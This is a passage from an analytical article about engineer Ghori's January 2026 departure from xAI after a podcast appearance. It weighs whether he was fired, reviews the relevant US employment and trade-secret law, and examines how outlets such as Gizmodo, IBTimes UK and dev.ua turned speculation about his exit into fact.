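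Some people doubted that xAI had fired Ghori, because much of what he said was already public. De Kraker's experience weakens that argument, since it suggests that xAI could treat a fact as confidential even after its own chief executive had announced it. It also shows that an employee can resign to avoid being fired, and "I have left xAI" would be accurate in that case too.

The two cases differ enough that it is hard to predict one from the other. De Kraker had ranked his employer's product below a rival's, while Ghori mostly praised xAI. De Kraker could have kept his job by deleting one post, but Ghori couldn't delete an episode that belonged to Morse. De Kraker also explained publicly why he had left, and Ghori didn't. If xAI had given Ghori a similar ultimatum, one might expect him to have mentioned it, unless he wanted to stay on good terms with the company.

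*Half of xAI's Co-Founders Have Left as Internal Exposures Reveal Grok's Crisis*, an article on the site AI Scroll, reports that xAI had also told De Kraker "never do that again" after he posted suggestions for improving Grok. In March 2026 he complained more broadly that the company was full of middle managers and office politics. That conflicts with Ghori's account of a flat organisation where nobody told him "no", but De Kraker had left before Ghori arrived and had reason to be bitter.

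### What an employer may restrict

US law lets employers protect business secrets but limits their power to stop staff talking about working conditions. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act covers information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and employers can protect other confidential information by contract. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, but not supervisors, when they act together over pay and conditions, which can include speaking to the press. Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to punish employees for disclosing working conditions, even when they act alone, but it doesn't permit the disclosure of trade secrets or proprietary information. Ghori's remarks about bunk beds, surges, management layers and the lack of a formal induction come closest to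 working conditions. His remarks about the emulators' design, the Tesla proposal and the rebuild with 20 agents are closer to business information, except where xAI or Musk had already made them public. The land remark is harder to classify, because a government permit is usually a public record while the terms of a private lease may be confidential. California's whistleblower law mainly covers reports to public authorities and to people with authority inside the company, so it is unlikely to cover remarks on a podcast. Devin Kim relies on that law in his suit, which alleges that he was dismissed for questioning Grok's safety. Most jobs in California are also "at will", which means that an employer can dismiss someone for no reason or for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

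Ghori isn't known to have sued xAI, but this is weak evidence of whether the company fired him. He may have had no legal claim or no wish to bring one, and Kim waited about nine months before filing his claim.

### A planned resignation or an unrelated cause

Ghori's history as a founder and his interest in space make it plausible that he chose to leave a large company after ten months to start something new. If he had already planned to leave, that would also explain his openness on the podcast and the friendly post.

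One would then expect a new project to appear fairly soon, but none has come to light. He may be working on something privately, or may have wanted a rest after ten months at xAI's pace. His recruiting is harder to reconcile with a departure planned weeks ahead, because an engineer who knows he is about to leave has little reason to ask strangers to join his team, though he could still have decided suddenly.

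Money may have been a reason to stay. Many American start-ups give employees none of their promised shares until they have worked there for a year, and Ghori left about two months short of that. If his contract had such a term, he would have forfeited those shares by resigning in January. But his terms aren't public, and AI companies have been relaxing this rule to attract engineers.

Ghori's departure may have had a cause unrelated to the interview, such as a family matter or a disagreement with a manager. The wave of exits in February and March makes a dispute within the company plausible. Fortune reported that Macrohard had been paused by mid-March. If the project was already in trouble in January, that might have given Ghori a reason to leave or xAI a reason to remove him. But Musk still ranked the project highly in February, and no report links Ghori to a dispute over it.

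Greg Yang stepped back from xAI because of Lyme disease about a day after Ghori's post, which shows how easily a departure could fall near the podcast without being related to it. Neither IBTimes UK nor the repost of Gizmodo's article found a connection between the two exits. Yang had helped Ghori find his first project at xAI, but Ghori was on another team by January, so Yang's illness gave Ghori no obvious reason to leave.

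## How the press linked the interview to the departure

No news outlet is known to have found out why Ghori left xAI, and only Business Insider, in *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk*, is known to have asked the people involved. Headlines still ranged from saying only that he left after the interview to stating as fact that xAI had fired him.

The interview had attracted some attention before Ghori left. On 16 January, Ashraf used the Cybertruck clip for a news story about Musk giving away a truck, and the next day liamzebedee wrote up the interview as a set of lessons in engineering and management. Neither treated it as a leak. After 19 January, reporters returned to the recording knowing that Ghori had left, and remarks that had seemed colourful began to look like possible reasons for a dismissal. By 20 January, *xAI Engineer Departs Company Days After Viral Podcast Appearance Revealing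 Internal Insights* described "widespread speculation" that he had given away confidential information.

### Headlines and evidence

Gizmodo's *Engineer at Elon Musk’s xAI Departs After Spilling the Beans* seems to have been the most influential report. A repost is timestamped 09:23 GMT on 22 January, so Gizmodo had published it by then. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua published *Elon Musk's xAI engineer fired after podcast appearance* about three hours later, judging by a time code in the article's web address.

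| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Cause given in the headline | Cause given in the text | Request for comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unsigned article | 20 January | Sequence only | Speculation about confidentiality, no confirmed reason | None mentioned |
| Gizmodo | By 22 January | Hinted ("spilling the beans") | Speculation that xAI fired him | None mentioned |
| dev.ua | 22 January | xAI fired him | Speculation that xAI fired him | None mentioned |
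| eWeek | 22 January | None (the headline is about AI "employees") | Openness "may have come at a personal price" | None mentioned |
| Business Insider | Same week | Sequence only | "Not clear" whether the two are related | xAI, Musk and Ghori, without reply |
| IBTimes UK | Same week | The podcast cost him his job | First states that the podcast led to his exit, then that "many believe" xAI let him go | None mentioned |
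| Rude Vulture | Undated | Hinted (xAI "parts ways" with him) | No reason known, but the timing "raises questions" | None mentioned |

Business Insider chose its words carefully. It described Ghori as "out", which suits a resignation as well as a dismissal.

IBTimes UK was much less careful. Its first paragraph repeated the headline's claim as fact, stating that the podcast appearance had "resulted in an unexpected and immediate exit". In the next paragraph, it wrote only that "many believe he was let go", without identifying any of them or explaining how they would know. It also wrote that Ghori's exit was "officially described as a departure". This makes it sound as if xAI had given an account that the public recognized as false, but the only known description was Ghori's post.

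dev.ua has a similar gap between headline and text. Translation doesn't explain it, because the Ukrainian headline uses a verb that means "dismissed".

The Times of India may have gone just as far. Its reported headline referred to "the full interview that got" Ghori "fired", with the last word in quotation marks. Those marks distance the newspaper from the word, but "got" still presents the interview as the cause. The headline is known only from the reference list of the machine-written *Insider Secrets of xAI*, and AI models sometimes invent references, so it is weak evidence.

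Some outlets treated the departure as a side issue. The Information headlined its article "How xAI Plans to Automate White-Collar Workers" and mentioned in passing that the engineer had left. eWeek also led with the virtual employees and covered his exit in a late section headed "The high cost of transparency", which implies that speaking openly harmed him.

The reports also disagree about which remark supposedly led to Ghori's departure. Gizmodo and IBTimes UK put the permits first. Rude Vulture connected the exit with the plan to rent computers in parked Teslas, and mentioned neither the permits nor the podcast. It wrote that details had "emerged" and that Ghori had spoken "during technical discussions", so a reader would not have learned that he had made the plan public himself. AI CERTs' *xAI Insider Leak* described the emulators' design as the most likely trade secret. Reporters with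 a source inside xAI would probably have agreed on the remark, so each outlet seems to have linked the departure to whichever part of the interview it found most striking.

### Republication

Three of the reports in the table, from Gizmodo, dev.ua and IBTimes UK, are roughly the same report. dev.ua credited Gizmodo and translated much of its article. IBTimes UK didn't name Gizmodo, but it covered the same topics in the same order, from the land lease through the turbines, the 20 agents and Anthropic's cut-off to Greg Yang's illness and the two co-founders whose exits Bloomberg had reported. Both it and the Gizmodo article ended with a joke about Musk putting a machine in charge of xAI. IBTimes UK also asked twice what Ghori revealed and answered twice in nearly the same words.

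A shared mistake supports the same conclusion. Gizmodo wrote that the Environmental Protection Agency had declared xAI's turbines illegal, which the agency's January rule had not done. IBTimes UK and dev.ua repeated the claim. A reader who compared the three articles would have found that they agreed, and might reasonably have thought the claim was confirmed.

Speculation that Ghori was fired spread in the same way. Gizmodo put "left" in quotation marks and reported that "the speculation is that he was fired", without naming anyone who held that view. IBTimes UK attributed the belief to "many", dev.ua stated it as fact in its headline, and none of the three added evidence.

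AI CERTs, which sells professional certificates, cited Moneycontrol and India Today as reporting that xAI had made no public statement. It was one of the few outlets to warn that correlation doesn't establish cause. But it used the phrase "Insider Leak" throughout, claimed without evidence that the episode had caused Tesla's share price to slip, and ended by recommending its own course in AI marketing. Its report that Musk sometimes inserts impossible requirements to test engineers looks like a garbled version of the hiring test in liamzebedee's notes.

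### Changes in retelling

Ghori had said he thought the land exception was for carnivals. Gizmodo reported that he "said they are typically for things like carnivals", which turns his guess into a statement about how the permits work, although it kept his "technically" and "I assume" in a direct quotation. The reporter introduced the passage by writing that Ghori "seemed to tip off the possibility" that xAI was "skirting regulations and getting dubious permits". Ghori had described an exception that local and state government offered, and using an available exception isn't necessarily evasion.

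Later reports used stronger language. IBTimes UK put the passage under the heading "Cutting Corners in Memphis". eWeek called the arrangement "a legal loophole usually reserved for traveling shows" and wrote that it had made the 122-day build possible, whereas Ghori had said only that it was the fastest way to get permits. eWeek also reported that Ghori "agreed" when Morse suggested that xAI was a carnival company. It left out Morse's laugh, which Business Insider had included, and this makes the joke read like an admission.

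Gizmodo probably started the mix-up between Ghori's 20 coding agents and his virtual employees when it placed the two stories side by side and linked them with the remark that "the reliance on agents can lead to confusion". A summary that Briefly attached to its Business Insider extracts mentions "organizational confusion amid rebuilding efforts". In February, Myers described a worker who ran a project with 20 emulators, which are different systems from the coding agents Ghori had talked about.

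FutureParty reversed the organisation-chart story, writing that people at xAI hadn't realised "they were reporting to an AI". In Ghori's version, the AI reported to him. The change turns a curiosity into a serious matter for employees, who would have been managed by software without knowing it.

**The Cybertruck.** The unsigned article credited Ghori with winning a colleague's truck. eWeek, two days later, got this right.

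Myers added the most to the story. He described humanemulator.co as an "xAI-sponsored website" and attributed its advertising to the company, including a price of 50 cents an hour for work that would cost $50 if a person did it. From this he concluded that xAI was promising clients savings of up to 99 per cent. The site also offered tax preparation and audits "with perfect accuracy".

Myers gave no evidence that xAI paid for or ran the site, and there is some reason to doubt that it did. Product Hunt's *Human Emulator, powered by Grok* (2026) lists a product of nearly the same name, launched on 29 January, two weeks after the interview came out. The listing advertises "1M+ digital workers ready for your tasks" and had three followers. An outside developer would describe a product built on xAI's model as "powered by Grok", whereas xAI would have little need to say that its own product ran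 on Grok. A launch by one of Musk's companies would also normally attract more than three followers.

The listing doesn't prove who made the product or that it belongs to the same people as humanemulator.co. But the timing and the figure of one million suggest that someone heard or read about the interview and borrowed its vocabulary. The promise of perfect accuracy also fits badly with Toby Pohlen's more sober remarks to xAI's staff that February. Without better evidence, the prices and slogans should not be attributed to xAI. Ghori isn't known to have said anything like them.

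### Public reaction

Viewers who liked the interview thought it would help xAI recruit. According to the unsigned article, they pointed to the flat structure and the freedom it gave engineers. Others accused Ghori of breaking a non-disclosure agreement by revealing details of xAI's power supply and its plans for the emulators. One widely shared post summed up the episode as "works for xAI > goes on podcast > absolutely unhinged amount of leaks > fired".

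The two sides were mostly reacting to different parts of the interview, so both could be right. An engineer looking for a job would have been interested in how xAI treats its staff, and a competitor in how it planned to run a million emulators. But some complaints assumed more than anyone outside xAI could know. Whether Ghori broke an agreement would depend on its wording, and none of the critics is known to have seen a contract he signed. The fear that his remarks about generators could help a saboteur also seems exaggerated, because campaigners had been publicly counting the turbines at Colossus long before the interview.

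Some YouTube commenters joked about the episode. dev.ua quoted one who called it "the first and last interview with anyone from xAI", and others wondered how many agreements Ghori had broken. The best-known person to suggest a link was the YouTuber MrBeast. Business Insider reported his speculation but said the link was unclear. He isn't known to have had any inside information, but he probably spread the theory to people who had never heard of Ghori.

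A smaller group thought that Ghori and xAI had parted by agreement or for some reason unrelated to the interview. This view got less coverage. The reports quoted a handful of comments and nobody seems to have counted the rest, so it is unknown how many people held each opinion.

### What the coverage left out

The carnival passage lasts 49 seconds, about 1 per cent of the episode. Gizmodo gave three of its nine paragraphs to the passage and the dispute over the turbines, with good reason, since the Memphis site was already controversial and an employee's remark about permits was news. But someone who read only Gizmodo or IBTimes UK would have thought Ghori talked mainly about regulation and AI agents.

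Most of the interview was about how engineers work. The press reported the details that involved a number or a prize, such as the $2.5 million commits and the Cybertruck, but mostly left out the reasoning behind them. Gizmodo, IBTimes UK and eWeek all omitted the hiring tests and the rule that an engineer who disagrees with Musk should run an experiment. They also omitted Ghori's habit of questioning every assumption behind a deadline, although Morse had advertised the episode partly for such advice.

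According to *Insider Secrets of xAI*, Ghori also talked about Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, and about Musk intervening directly when he sees Grok give a wrong answer on X. Ghori reportedly described working out what is true as a chicken-and-egg problem for AI and connected it with the fundamentals of physics. The summary is machine-written, so it is a guide to the subjects he covered but not to his words.

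Gizmodo and IBTimes UK both ended by mentioning the scandal over Grok's image tools, which people had been using to "undress" others in photographs. Neither reported what Ghori had just said about how xAI corrects Grok's mistakes, though it was obviously relevant to the scandal.
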